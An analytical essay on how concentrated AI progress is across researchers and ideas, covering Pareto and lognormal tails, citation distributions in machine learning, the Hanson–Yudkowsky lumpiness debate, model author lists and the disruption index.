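# How much of AI progress comes from a few researchers and a few ideas

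## What it means for contributions to be heavy-tailed

People who study progress in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where it comes from. Some attribute most of it to a few breakthroughs and the few people behind them. Others think it is the sum of many modest improvements by thousands of researchers and engineers, and that the famous breakthroughs are only the most visible part. The answer affects how much a laboratory gains from one more researcher.

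Those who hold the concentrated view often say that contributions to AI are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large contributions make up much of the total, as a few large fortunes make up much of personal wealth. But "contributions" may mean ideas or people, and the phrase tends to combine three separate claims. The first is that a few ideas account for most progress, the second is that a few people account for most of the good ideas, and the third and strongest is that nobody else would soon have done what those people did.

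The transformer shows how value could be concentrated in a few ideas without being concentrated in a few people. It is the neural-network design behind most of today's language models, and a group at Google introduced it in 2017 in a paper titled "Attention Is All You Need". In *Transformer*, the company's announcement of the work, Uszkoreit (2017) explained that the leading approaches to language at the time relied on recurrent neural networks, which take in a text one word after another. The new design beat them at translating English into German and French, and it took less computation to train. Even if this one idea accounts for a large part of the progress since then, it would not follow that a few people produce most of the valuable ideas. The paper has eight authors, and the idea has several parts. *AI Transformed*, an interview with one of the eight, Noam Shazeer, credits him with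 multi-headed self-attention, the component that relates each word to the others in several ways at once. If every large idea came from a different group of eight, ideas could differ greatly in value while people's contributions remained fairly equal.

Even if the same eight people had also produced every later breakthrough, that would not show that the field needed them. Other researchers had already published close precursors of the transformer, and one of them might have reached something similar a year or two later. In that case, the counterfactual contribution of the eight (the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them) would be the value of having the transformer sooner, which is much less than the value of having it at all.

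### Normal, lognormal and Pareto distributions

In a normal distribution, or bell curve, values cluster around an average and large departures from it are extremely rare. QuantEcon's teaching text *Heavy-Tailed Distributions* shows a million random draws from a normal distribution, none of which is as far as 5 standard deviations from the average. Human height roughly follows this pattern. The tallest adult on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, whereas the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town (Newman 2005, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*).

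A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows a normal distribution, so each equal step up in the logarithm multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Suppose scientists' output is lognormal and about one in six produces at least twice the median. Then about one in 44 produces at least four times the median, and about one in 740 at least eight times. With each doubling, a smaller share of the scientists who reached the previous level reach the next.

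In a Pareto distribution, also known as a power law, the fraction of people above some value x is (x/m)^(−α), where m is the smallest value in the distribution and α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means more inequality. Doubling x always divides the number of people above it by the same factor, however large x already is. With α = 1.5, that factor is 2.8.

We can use this to calculate how much of the total the people at the top hold. Those above x make up a fraction p = (x/m)^(−α) of the population and hold a fraction (x/m)^(−(α−1)) of the total. Eliminating x shows that the top fraction p holds p^(1−1/α) of the total. Newman derives the same formula, but his α is larger by one because he defines it on the density of the distribution, so readers who compare published exponents need to check which convention each author uses.

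With α = 1.5, the top 1% hold 0.01^(1/3), or about 22%, of the total. The "80/20 rule", under which the top 20% hold 80%, requires a smaller α. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) gives the exact value, which in the notation used here is log₄ 5, or about 1.16.

| Tail exponent α | Held by the top 1% | Held by the top 10% | Held by the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 22% | 34% |
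| 2 | 10% | 32% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 46% | 58% |
| 1.16 | 53% | 73% | 80% |

The formula holds only for α above 1. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite in theory, and in practice the total depends on whichever value happens to be largest in the sample.

Lognormal and Pareto distributions are notoriously difficult to tell apart in real data, though the lognormal usually seems to fit better, according to *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Researchers can therefore mistake one for the other. Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017), for example, argue in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?* that an influential claim of power laws in ordinary job performance does not follow from its own premises. The literature review behind the 80,000 Hours summary, Daniel and Todd's *How much does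 performance differ between people?* (2021), recommends asking how heavy a tail is instead of whether it counts as heavy. This seems right. Calling contributions to AI heavy-tailed tells the reader very little without a number, because among the heavy-tailed quantities Daniel and Todd collected, the share of the top 1% ranges from about 4%, for the number of papers scientists write, to over 80%, for the equity of start-ups that passed through the investment programme Y Combinator.

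### How such tails arise

Heavy tails can come from abilities that multiply. Suppose one researcher is 1.5 times as good as another at each of five skills, such as choosing problems, mathematics, programming, interpreting results and persuading colleagues. The better researcher would produce 1.5 times as much if output were the sum of the five skills, but 7.6 times as much (1.5 to the fifth power) if it were their product. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution, so products tend towards a lognormal one. 80,000 Hours describes a related model called "o-ring" production, in which a task has many steps and every one must succeed. It is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a task has 50 steps, a person who gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it about 60% of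 the time, while a person who gets each step right 95% of the time finishes it about 8% of the time.

Contributions can also become heavy-tailed without any difference in ability. Price (1976), in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, worked out what happens when success makes further success more likely. His model has many urns, each starting with one red ball and one black. You draw a ball from the first urn. If it is red, you count a success, put it back with another red ball, and draw again. If it is black, you move on to the next urn. The chance of success is 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 on the second and 3/4 on the third. A tenth of the urns will end with at least nine successes, and about one in a thousand will have at least 999, even though all the urns started identical. If papers, citations or grants accumulate in the same way, a field of equally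 able people will produce a few who are very successful and many who are little known.

The two routes produce similar distributions, so the shape of a distribution is not enough to determine which one produced it. In *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (2026), Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis studied American computer science faculty who compete for research awards, among other groups. They started from the question of whether a heavy tail reflects runaway dominance or a fair chance for skill to accumulate. The difference matters for hiring because past luck does not carry over to future work.

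### Output across scientists

Lotka's law is the oldest regularity in this area. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists listed in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916, and of physicists in a historical handbook. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) restates his finding that the number of people with n publications is about 1/n² of the number with one, and that about 60% of all authors have only one. For every hundred authors with a single paper, there are 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. If nobody wrote more than a hundred papers, the 6% of authors with ten or more would have written about 45% of the literature. Price showed that his urn model produces the same inverse-square pattern for large n, so Lotka's law is compatible with equal talent. The law also counts papers without regard to their quality.

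In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues made the best-known attempt to separate ability from luck by measurement. They started with 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals since 1893 and kept the 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and at least one every five years. They scored each paper by its citations in the ten years after publication. A scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of his or her papers.

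Sinatra and colleagues modelled a paper's citations as Q × p, where p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from a distribution all scientists share, and Q is specific to the scientist and constant through a career. They rejected a simpler model in which scientists differ only in how many papers they write, because scientists whose other papers did well also had better best papers than that model would allow. They assumed that p, Q and the number of papers a scientist writes are lognormally distributed, and estimated the variances of their logarithms as 0.93, 0.21 and 0.33 respectively. For a single paper, luck therefore accounts for roughly 80% of the variation in the logarithm of citations, and the scientist for the remaining 20%. Over a long career, luck largely averages out and the differences between scientists remain. In this model, a scientist with a Q of 1.2 must write at least 100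 papers to expect one of them to get 30 citations, while a scientist with a Q of 10 can expect about 250 citations for the best of 100 papers.

How heavy is the resulting tail? Daniel and Todd simulated the fitted model with a million scientists at a time. The top 1% received 7.2% of all citations and the most prolific 1% wrote 4.0% of all papers. For Q alone the top 1% held 3.1%. In terms of the Pareto formula, the citation figure corresponds to an α of about 2.3, which is a long way from 80/20. It is still well above ordinary work. A scientist at the 99th percentile gets 7.5 times the citations of the median one, whereas in jobs such as cooking the 99th percentile produces 1.7 times the median. (Daniel and Todd also credit the top 1% in such jobs with 3.7% of output, but that is hard to square with their own percentiles, which imply a little under 2%.)

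These numbers describe people who stayed in physics for decades, whereas Lotka counted everyone who ever published. Much of the greater inequality in his data comes from the many authors who published only once. It is also unclear what Q measures. Sinatra and colleagues concede that it may reflect a scientist's education or institution as well as talent, and *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that citations can be modeled without it. In that model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so well-known papers become better known. An upgraded version could also explain why some people have many highly cited papers. Q also need not be constant. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) modifies the Q model so that a person's Q rises for a period. The finding that individuals differ persistently in their citations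 seems solid to me only as a description, and attributing those differences to ability is an inference.

### Training, computation and log share

Citations are an indirect measure of an idea's value. Language models allow a more direct one, based on how developers train them. A language model is a neural network with many adjustable values, called parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, the developer runs the network over a large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A number called the loss measures how badly it predicted the actual next token, and the training program then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens.

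Training computation is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Developers can reach a lower loss by using more computation or better methods. Better methods produce algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which developers would have to increase computation to get the same performance without it. A method that halves the computation needed has a gain of 2.

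Gains of this kind multiply, at least when the improvements do not interfere with each other. Improvements with gains of 2, 5 and 10 together give a gain of 100, so it would be wrong to add the gains and credit the largest with 10/17 of the total. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so an improvement's log share is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The log shares here are 15%, 35% and 50%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses the same method to compare a gain of about 7 from the transformer with a total gain of about 20,000 over nine years, which gives the transformer a log share of about 20%.

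Log shares make progress look more even than the raw factors do. In the example, the improvement worth 10 supplied half of the progress measured in logs, but without it the total gain would fall by nine tenths, from 100 to 10, and a developer would need ten times the computation for the same result.

Evidence about AI itself comes from citation counts, author lists, experiments that remove one improvement at a time, and a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. The field's history also includes cases where several groups found the same idea, and cases where leading researchers left or died. Other evidence includes what companies pay for researchers, expert guesses about how many people could build a leading model, and formal models of what one more researcher adds. Most of this evidence is about either ideas or people, not both.

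## Citation counts and what they measure

Researchers cite the earlier papers they use, so citation counts give a rough idea of how unequal papers are in value. Nearly every published paper in every field has a citation count, which makes it possible to compare machine learning with other sciences, though the counts measure papers rather than researchers.

### How concentrated citations are

The citation counts for the most famous AI papers are very large and surprisingly uncertain. In April 2025 the journal *Nature* ranked the century's most-cited papers using five databases, which Zhang (2025), in *21世纪被引用最多的文章*, lists as Web of Science, Scopus, OpenAlex, Dimensions and Google Scholar. First place went to a 2016 Microsoft paper on residual networks, which use shortcuts between layers to make much deeper networks trainable. Slashdot's *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century* gives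 it between 103,756 and 254,074 citations, depending on the database. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the current period of deep learning, came eighth, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, give the transformer paper over 20,000 citations in OpenAlex, but warn that OpenAlex may undercount citations to the most famous papers because it counts different versions separately.

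To judge concentration, we need to know what share of all citations such papers receive. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) provides a baseline from before deep learning. The top 3% of conference papers received more than half of the citations to conference papers, while the top 7% of journal articles received half of the citations to journal articles. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) covers 1,066 papers from a Brazilian AI conference. Half of them have at most two citations, and the top 1% received 27% of the citations.

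Papers at leading conferences get far more citations, but those citations are also spread very unequally. *Do top conferences contain well cited papers or junk?* (2019) reports that 23% of papers from the 2014 meeting of CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, had more than 100 citations after five years. The most cited paper had 10,000, and the median for papers presented as posters was 43.

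Li and colleagues compared 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences. They ranked the papers in each subfield by citations and fitted a curve in which citations fall as a power of rank. The curve was generally steepest for machine learning, meaning citations were most concentrated there, and flattest for web search and information retrieval. This ordering is more useful than the numbers, because the paper prints exponents of around 1,000, apparently due to a misplaced decimal point, and the curve fits badly for the most-cited papers. It implies about 1.4 million citations for the leading vision paper of 2015–2019, whereas the most-cited vision papers average about 8,000 in the same database.

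The concentration of citations has also changed over time. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) describes an exceptionally long head of highly cited papers at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, between 2014 and 2017, which shrank after 2020. Some of that decline may only reflect that recent papers have had less time to collect citations.

The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* summarises a study by Hao and colleagues in which less than a quarter of papers receive 80% of citations. This widely reported figure covers papers in biology, chemistry and other natural sciences that use AI as a tool, so it does not measure citations in machine-learning research.

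### The dispute over lumpiness

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since the late 2000s about whether AI progress is "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few large advances. If it does, one such advance might put a team far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program learned only by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in three days. Its design was simpler than that of earlier versions, with one neural network instead of two, and it used none of the knowledge that people had built up over centuries of play. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected capability to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies. On that view, a single laboratory should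 not have got so far with a simple general method. Yudkowsky also stressed how quickly Go programs had improved. In about two years, they had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far out of professionals' reach.

Hanson replied that one very large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. This seems only partly right. If the sizes of advances follow a Pareto distribution, an advance at least a hundred times the size of the smallest has a probability of one in 1,000 when the tail exponent is 1.5, and one in 100,000 when it is 2.5. A single large advance could therefore be quite informative if its size were known. But nobody can place AlphaGo Zero on such a scale, and it attracted attention because it was the most striking of many results. It also combined several existing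 ideas, including residual networks, as Yudkowsky acknowledges.

Yudkowsky and Hanson's disagreement also covered Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, judges that Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, since modern language models do not need it. But these models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so accumulated human knowledge matters for them in a way it did not for AlphaGo Zero.

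In March 2018 Hanson proposed a test that did not depend on single examples. He assumed that larger advances attract more citations, so a field whose advances vary more in size should have more unequal citations. Yet the distribution of citations looks almost the same in most fields once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Fields therefore probably do not differ much in how lumpy their progress is. Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit the pattern, and invited anyone who disagreed to look for unusually unequal citations there. He added that, according to a large literature, most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements.

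Hanson quoted a review in *Science* by Fortunato and colleagues on the shape that citation distributions share across fields. The finding comes from *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008), which examined 14 fields, mainly using papers published in 1999. Papers with 100 citations were about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. But when Radicchi and colleagues divided each paper's citations by its field's average, all 14 fields lay close to one lognormal curve, with a variance of 1.3 for the logarithm of citations. An aerospace paper with 20 citations (3.5 times its field's average) therefore ranks higher in its field than a developmental biology paper with 100 citations (2.6 times its field's average).

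### How similar the fields really are

The next table compares some of the measured shares for computer science with that curve. It includes ten conferences, mostly on computer systems, from *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025). The last column is calculated from the lognormal formula.

| Papers | Top group | Measured share of citations | Share on the common curve |
|---|---|---|---|
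| Computer science conferences, 2009 study | 3% | over 50% | 23% |
| Computer science journals, 2009 study | 7% | over 50% | 37% |
| Brazilian AI conference | 1% | 27% | 12% |
| Ten systems conferences, average | 18–20% | 47% | about 60% |

The first three groups are more concentrated than the curve, and the last is less concentrated. Much of the difference comes from how the studies select and group papers. The first three groups include uncited papers and mix papers of different ages, both of which raise the top papers' share of citations. Radicchi and colleagues left out uncited papers and compared papers of the same age. The 2009 study found less inequality within single venues than across the whole field.

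In the Brazilian data, most of the excess concentration comes from about eleven papers at the very top, which average roughly 175 citations each. Below them, the distribution is close to the common curve. A paper at the 90th percentile has 2.15 times the average number of citations, against 2.25 on the curve, and one at the 99th percentile has 7.2 times the average, against 7.4. *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) reports a similar pattern in other fields, where a lognormal curve fits most papers but the most-cited ones follow a power law, with a tail exponent of about 1.8 in the convention used here. Comparing only the main part of the distribution could therefore miss the few papers that the argument about breakthroughs is about.

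The common curve is also not fully universal. The only computer science in the original sample was 704 journal papers on cybernetics, whereas machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the exercise with 184 fields. They took the top tenth of all papers after rescaling and calculated what proportion of each field's papers fell into that group. If the curve were universal, the proportion would be about 10% in every field. It was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. When they left out uncited papers, only 23 of 176 fields were outside that range, compared with 14 expected. The deviations were larger when they counted citations over three years instead of ten. This weakens Hanson's test for recent papers, where he most wanted to use it,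 because their citations can only be counted over a short period.

In 2012 Radicchi and Castellano restored the common curve by raising the rescaled counts to a power that varies between fields, as *Science of science* (2022) explains. This makes papers in different fields easier to compare, but it loses part of what Hanson needed, because fields that require different powers have different degrees of inequality. The differences are not enormous, though. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) puts the standard deviation of the logarithm of citation counts between 1 and 1.2 across fields, journals and institutions. The top 1% of papers would then hold between 9% and 13% of citations.

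*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test that Hanson proposed. It uses OpenAlex data to measure how unequally citations were distributed among computer science papers in each year. The measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper gets them all. It stayed at about 0.60 until 2017, then rose to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly. The curve of Radicchi and colleagues has a Gini coefficient of 0.58. If the distribution stayed lognormal, the rise would mean that the top 1% of papers went from receiving about 13% of citations to about 19%.

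Hanson did not expect this result, but it does not refute him. Lu and colleagues covered all of computer science, and AI's share of its publications grew from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025. A change in the mix of subfields can raise the Gini even if no subfield becomes more unequal. The keywords of computer science papers also became more concentrated after 2017, so more researchers may have been crowding into the same topics. They would then cite the same few papers more often, even if the advances in those papers were no larger than before.

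### From equal shapes to small advances

AI progress could depend heavily on a few papers even if machine learning had the same citation distribution as other fields. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson says that citations are "not that lumpy" in any field, because the most-cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of the total. On the common curve, the top 10% of papers receive 44% of citations. Hanson emphasises that this leaves more than half for the other 90%, but it also means that the average paper in the top tenth has seven times as many citations as the average paper outside it. *Lumpiness*, a set of wiki notes on the debate, objects by asking whether Yudkowsky's argument would still work with ordinary lumpiness. I think this is a good objection, because Hanson's test is whether AI is unusual, which doesn't settle how much it depends on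 a few advances.

Hanson noticed another weakness soon after he published the argument. Citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. The best idea might be worth twice as much as the tenth-best in one field and a thousand times as much in another. If researchers simply cite the best available work most, the best paper could still get 1,000 citations and the tenth-best 200 in both fields. Hanson thought it would be surprising if citations worked this way and wanted clear evidence before accepting it.

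Citations attract more citations, and *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (2014) reviews several measurements of this in physics journals. If one paper has twice as many citations as another, an early estimate implies that it will gain new citations about 1.9 times as fast. Redner, in *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review*, found a pattern consistent with exactly twice as fast, and a later analysis implies about 2.4 times. Price's urn model shows how unequal citation counts can become through such a process without any differences in merit. If citing habits are similar across fields, they could produce similar citation distributions even where the underlying advances are very different.

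The measurements do not show that the extra citations are undeserved, because a better paper would also have more citations already and keep gaining them faster than a worse one. The review that Hanson quoted describes a model that combines cumulative advantage with ageing and a "fitness" specific to each paper, and reports that only a tiny fraction of papers do not fit the model. Fitness captures a paper's appeal to other scientists, which may differ from how much the paper improves AI systems.

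Progress can also be sudden without any single large idea. *Lumpiness* describes a case in which researchers need many small insights and see little improvement until the last one is in place. A commenter on Hanson's post gave the atomic bomb as an example. Many of the steps towards it added nothing to the yield by themselves, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Citations spread evenly over those steps would accurately record where the ideas came from, but they would be a poor guide to how suddenly the capability arrived.

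Citation counts also miss unpublished work. This was a minor problem in 2018, because the results that had impressed people, including AlphaGo Zero, were public. Frontier laboratories now leave much of their work unpublished, and it is hard to know which way this biases the counts. Companies have a reason to keep their most valuable ideas secret, which would make published research look less concentrated than all research. But they also withhold a lot of routine engineering, which would make published research look more concentrated.

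### Whether citations track contribution

Researchers tend to cite what they use. The most-cited papers of the century do not include those on mRNA vaccines, CRISPR gene editing or the first measurement of gravitational waves. Papers on methods and software rank much higher. According to Zhang's account of the *Nature* analysis, scientists say they value theory and discoveries as well but cite methods more. A standard dataset or training method can collect a citation from each project that uses it. This may be less of a distortion in AI than in biology, since a widely used method is often what the field was trying to produce. Citation counts do favour contributions that have a name and a paper over the many adjustments that engineers copy from each other's code.

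Citations can also fall while an idea remains in use. Lu and colleagues show that the shares of citations going to the original AlexNet and transformer papers each peaked and then declined. The field's dependence on the transformer has not fallen in the same way. Researchers stop citing the original paper once every reader knows the idea, or they cite a recent model that includes it instead.

When several papers contain versions of an idea, later authors usually cite the one that became popular, and in neural-network research this has led to long disputes about who deserves credit. The disruption index, which measures whether later work cites a paper instead of the earlier work it built on, does not distinguish a new idea from a successful restatement.

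Researchers' connections seem to matter as well. *Beyond Content* (2025) examined papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, and found a correlation between their citations and their authors' positions in the network of collaborations. This could be because well-connected researchers write better papers or because other people are more likely to notice their work. Alberto Martín Martín, an information scientist quoted by Scientific American, calls raw citation counts "crude metrics" and says that some researchers have learnt to manipulate them.

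Test-of-time awards are a partial check on citation counts, since a committee chooses an older paper for its lasting influence. NeurIPS gave its 2022 award to the AlexNet paper, which is also near the top of the citation rankings. But committee members know which papers are famous, which makes such agreement weaker evidence. The awards also go to only one or two papers a year, so they don't measure the combined value of the thousands of others.

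The Ortega hypothesis holds that experimental science owes much of its progress to mediocre people doing narrow work. It is named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who made this claim in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930). Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested it in 1972 using citations in physics. They found that physicists mostly cited a small number of scientists, and tentatively suggested that science might progress just as fast with fewer people. Bornmann and colleagues reached a similar view in 2010, after finding in several fields that highly cited papers drew more heavily on earlier highly cited papers than moderately cited papers did.

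These results count against the hypothesis only if reference lists record what a paper depended on. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts objected in the 1980s that authors leave out many of their influences. The objection applies strongly to machine learning, where a team that designs a large training run may have learned from dozens of minor papers which methods were not worth trying, and has little reason to cite them. I would therefore not conclude from citations that most researchers could leave AI without slowing it down, because the counts would be the same whether their work was useless or useful in ways that nobody writes down.

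## Author lists, team size and disruptive work

Citation counts describe papers, so they cannot show how many people AI progress depends on. The lists of names that developers publish with their models have grown from a handful of people to several hundred in less than a decade. These lists show that many people take part in building a model, but give little information about how much each of them adds.

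### How many names

The papers that introduced OpenAI's first three GPT models had four, six and 31 authors. The bibliography of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by Xu, Lin and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives long author lists for the transformer, Codex (OpenAI's 2021 model for writing code) and Gemma 2 (Google's 2024 family of smaller open models). DeepSeek credited 318 people for V4 itself. Three months later, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), by Xu, Li and colleagues, it credited about 590.

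Some lists from 2026 are much shorter. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 authors for a coding model. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Knutsen, Prutianova and colleagues, 2026) names 53 people who built or sponsored a model in Google's Gemma family.

| Date | Model or paper | Names | Who is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Transformer | 8 | Authors |
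| 2018 | GPT-1 | 4 | Authors |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 6 | Authors |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 31 | Authors |
| 2021 | Codex | 58 | Authors |
| 2024 | Gemma 2 | about 195 | Authors, including senior executives |
| March 2026 | IQuest-Coder-V1 | 38 | 8 core contributors, 23 other contributors, 6 leaders and advisers, 1 corresponding author |
| June 2026 | *DeepSeek-V4* | 318 | 270 in research and engineering, 48 in business and compliance |
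| August 2026 | DiffusionGemma | 53 | 20 core contributors, 19 other contributors, 4 leads, 10 sponsors |
| September 2026 | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | about 590 | 465 in research and engineering, about 125 in business and compliance |

The two DeepSeek lists are the easiest to compare, because the company used the same two categories in both. The number of people listed under research and engineering rose by 72% in the three months between them. Yet V4.1-Flash has only 552 billion parameters, against 1.6 trillion for the largest version of V4, and the two perform about equally well in DeepSeek's own tests. Some of the additional people presumably worked on image input, which V4 lacked. Even so, the longer list probably reflects how fast the company was growing more than how many people such a model requires.

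The categories in DeepSeek's author lists also shift between reports. At least six names listed under research and engineering in the V4 report appear under business and compliance in the V4.1-Flash report. Both lists include people who had already left, so they do not show the size of the team on any particular date.

Companies credit managers in different ways, and one company may change its practice from one report to the next. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is an author of the Gemma 2 paper. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) includes him in a single alphabetical list of contributors. A month later, the DiffusionGemma team named him as one of its ten sponsors. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026), from the company Reflection, also uses an alphabetical list. Such a list doesn't distinguish someone who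 designed the network from someone who spent a week testing it.

Even a short author list can be unreliable. The IQuest report lists its team twice, once as authors and once by role. One list has X. Ma where the other has Xi Lin, and only one includes Jing Yang. The team's own name also appears among the individual contributors.

Other people contribute without appearing by name. DeepSeek's V4 team thanks "Dolly Deng and other testers", and the DiffusionGemma team thanks the whole Gemma team in a single entry. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek asked employees and outside partners to use the model in their daily work and report its failures, then turned those examples into training tasks. An accountant who reported a useful failure may have improved the model, but someone at a partner company who did the same would have been unlikely to appear on the list.

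A list of 590 names is therefore compatible with almost any distribution of contributions. It would look the same whether the top six people did a fifth of the work or everyone did an equal share.

### How developers divide the work

Credit lists that separate people by function are more informative. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had headings for pre-training, long context, vision, reinforcement learning and alignment, evaluation and analysis, and deployment. Under pre-training, it credited people for data, distributed training infrastructure, checking that the hardware computed correctly, and "training run babysitting", or watching the run and intervening when something went wrong. Few of these jobs involve inventing a new method, but several could ruin the model if done badly.

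*K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists who worked on each kind of training data for a family of open-source language models. It names 11 people for pre-training data and 17 for mid-training data, a more selective collection of text for a later stage of training. Another 30 entries are for post-training data, which developers use to turn a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and solves problems.

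These 58 entries refer to only 35 people, so adding up the sections would overstate the number of people by two thirds. Seven worked on all three kinds of data, and one of them, Mikhail Yurochkin, led both the pre-training and mid-training work. The overlap is a rough sign of who had the broadest influence, since people who worked on every stage could carry lessons from one to the next. But a specialist who fixed one serious problem might have mattered more than someone who helped a little with everything.

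All 35 are "core contributors". In the IQuest report, only eight of 38 authors have that title. The DiffusionGemma team lists 20 core contributors, eight of whom led a particular workstream. It separately lists four overall leads and 11 people who worked on the software framework for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The title seems to mean someone who did a substantial part of the work, but each developer sets a different threshold. Comparing the number of core contributors across companies is therefore not much better than comparing the total number of names.

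Long lists of people who work on data and infrastructure don't show how much that work improves a model, though DeepSeek's team attributes nearly all of V4.1-Flash's post-training gains to better data and training environments. Someone who believes a few researchers drive progress could still argue that most of the people listed carried out a small group's ideas. Testing this requires some measure of what teams of different sizes produce.

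### The disruption index

The best-known study of this kind covers all of science. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) asked whether small teams introduce new directions while large teams develop existing ones. The preprint covers 42 million journal articles from 1954 to 2014, American patents from 2002 to 2014, and software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2019, extended the total to 65 million items.

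Wu and colleagues used the disruption index, which depends on what later papers cite. They sorted later papers into those that cite the paper in question but none of its references (F of them), those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references (B), and those that cite at least one of the references but not the paper (R). The index is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

The disruption index runs from −1 to 1. A high value means that later researchers cite the paper but not the work it built on. A negative value means that they usually cite both, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the paper developed the earlier work.

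Suppose a new paper cites a single earlier one. Of ten later papers, six cite only the new paper, two cite both, and two cite only the earlier one, so D is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. If all eight papers that cite the new one also cited the earlier one, D would be −0.8.

Disruption fell steadily as teams grew from one person to fifty, by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Ten-person teams were 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper, but very unlikely to write a highly disruptive one. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to be cited.

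People who prefer small teams may simply choose different problems. To check this, Wu and colleagues compared papers the same scientist wrote in teams of different sizes, and about two thirds of the effect remained. After they also controlled for topic, more than 60% of the original effect remained.

These are large fractions of a small effect. Among papers by the same scientist, each additional team member lowered D by 0.00018. Going from one author to ten would lower it by less than 0.002, on a scale from −1 to 1. The main results look much larger because Wu and colleagues ranked papers by disruption and reported percentiles. Most papers score very close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past many others.

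### Missing references and citation inflation

A paper with no recorded references gets a score of 1, because the database shows no later papers citing its references. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts in scholarly citation practice* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) points to evidence that such gaps are more common among early papers. Early papers also tend to have fewer authors, so these gaps could make small teams look disruptive. Incomplete links may also affect the software results, since 69% of the GitHub projects had the maximum score.

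Petersen and colleagues had raised a broader objection a year earlier, in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023). Reference lists have grown much longer over time, which pushes the index towards zero.

Suppose the paper in the earlier example had also cited a famous paper. Three of the six later papers that had counted toward F also cite the famous one. Ten further papers cite the famous one but neither the example paper nor its original reference. F is now 3, B is 5 and R is 12, so D is (3 − 5)/20, or −0.1. One additional reference has changed the paper from disruptive to developmental, although its content and the papers that cite it are the same. Large teams have longer reference lists, so this effect could lower their scores even if their work were just as original.

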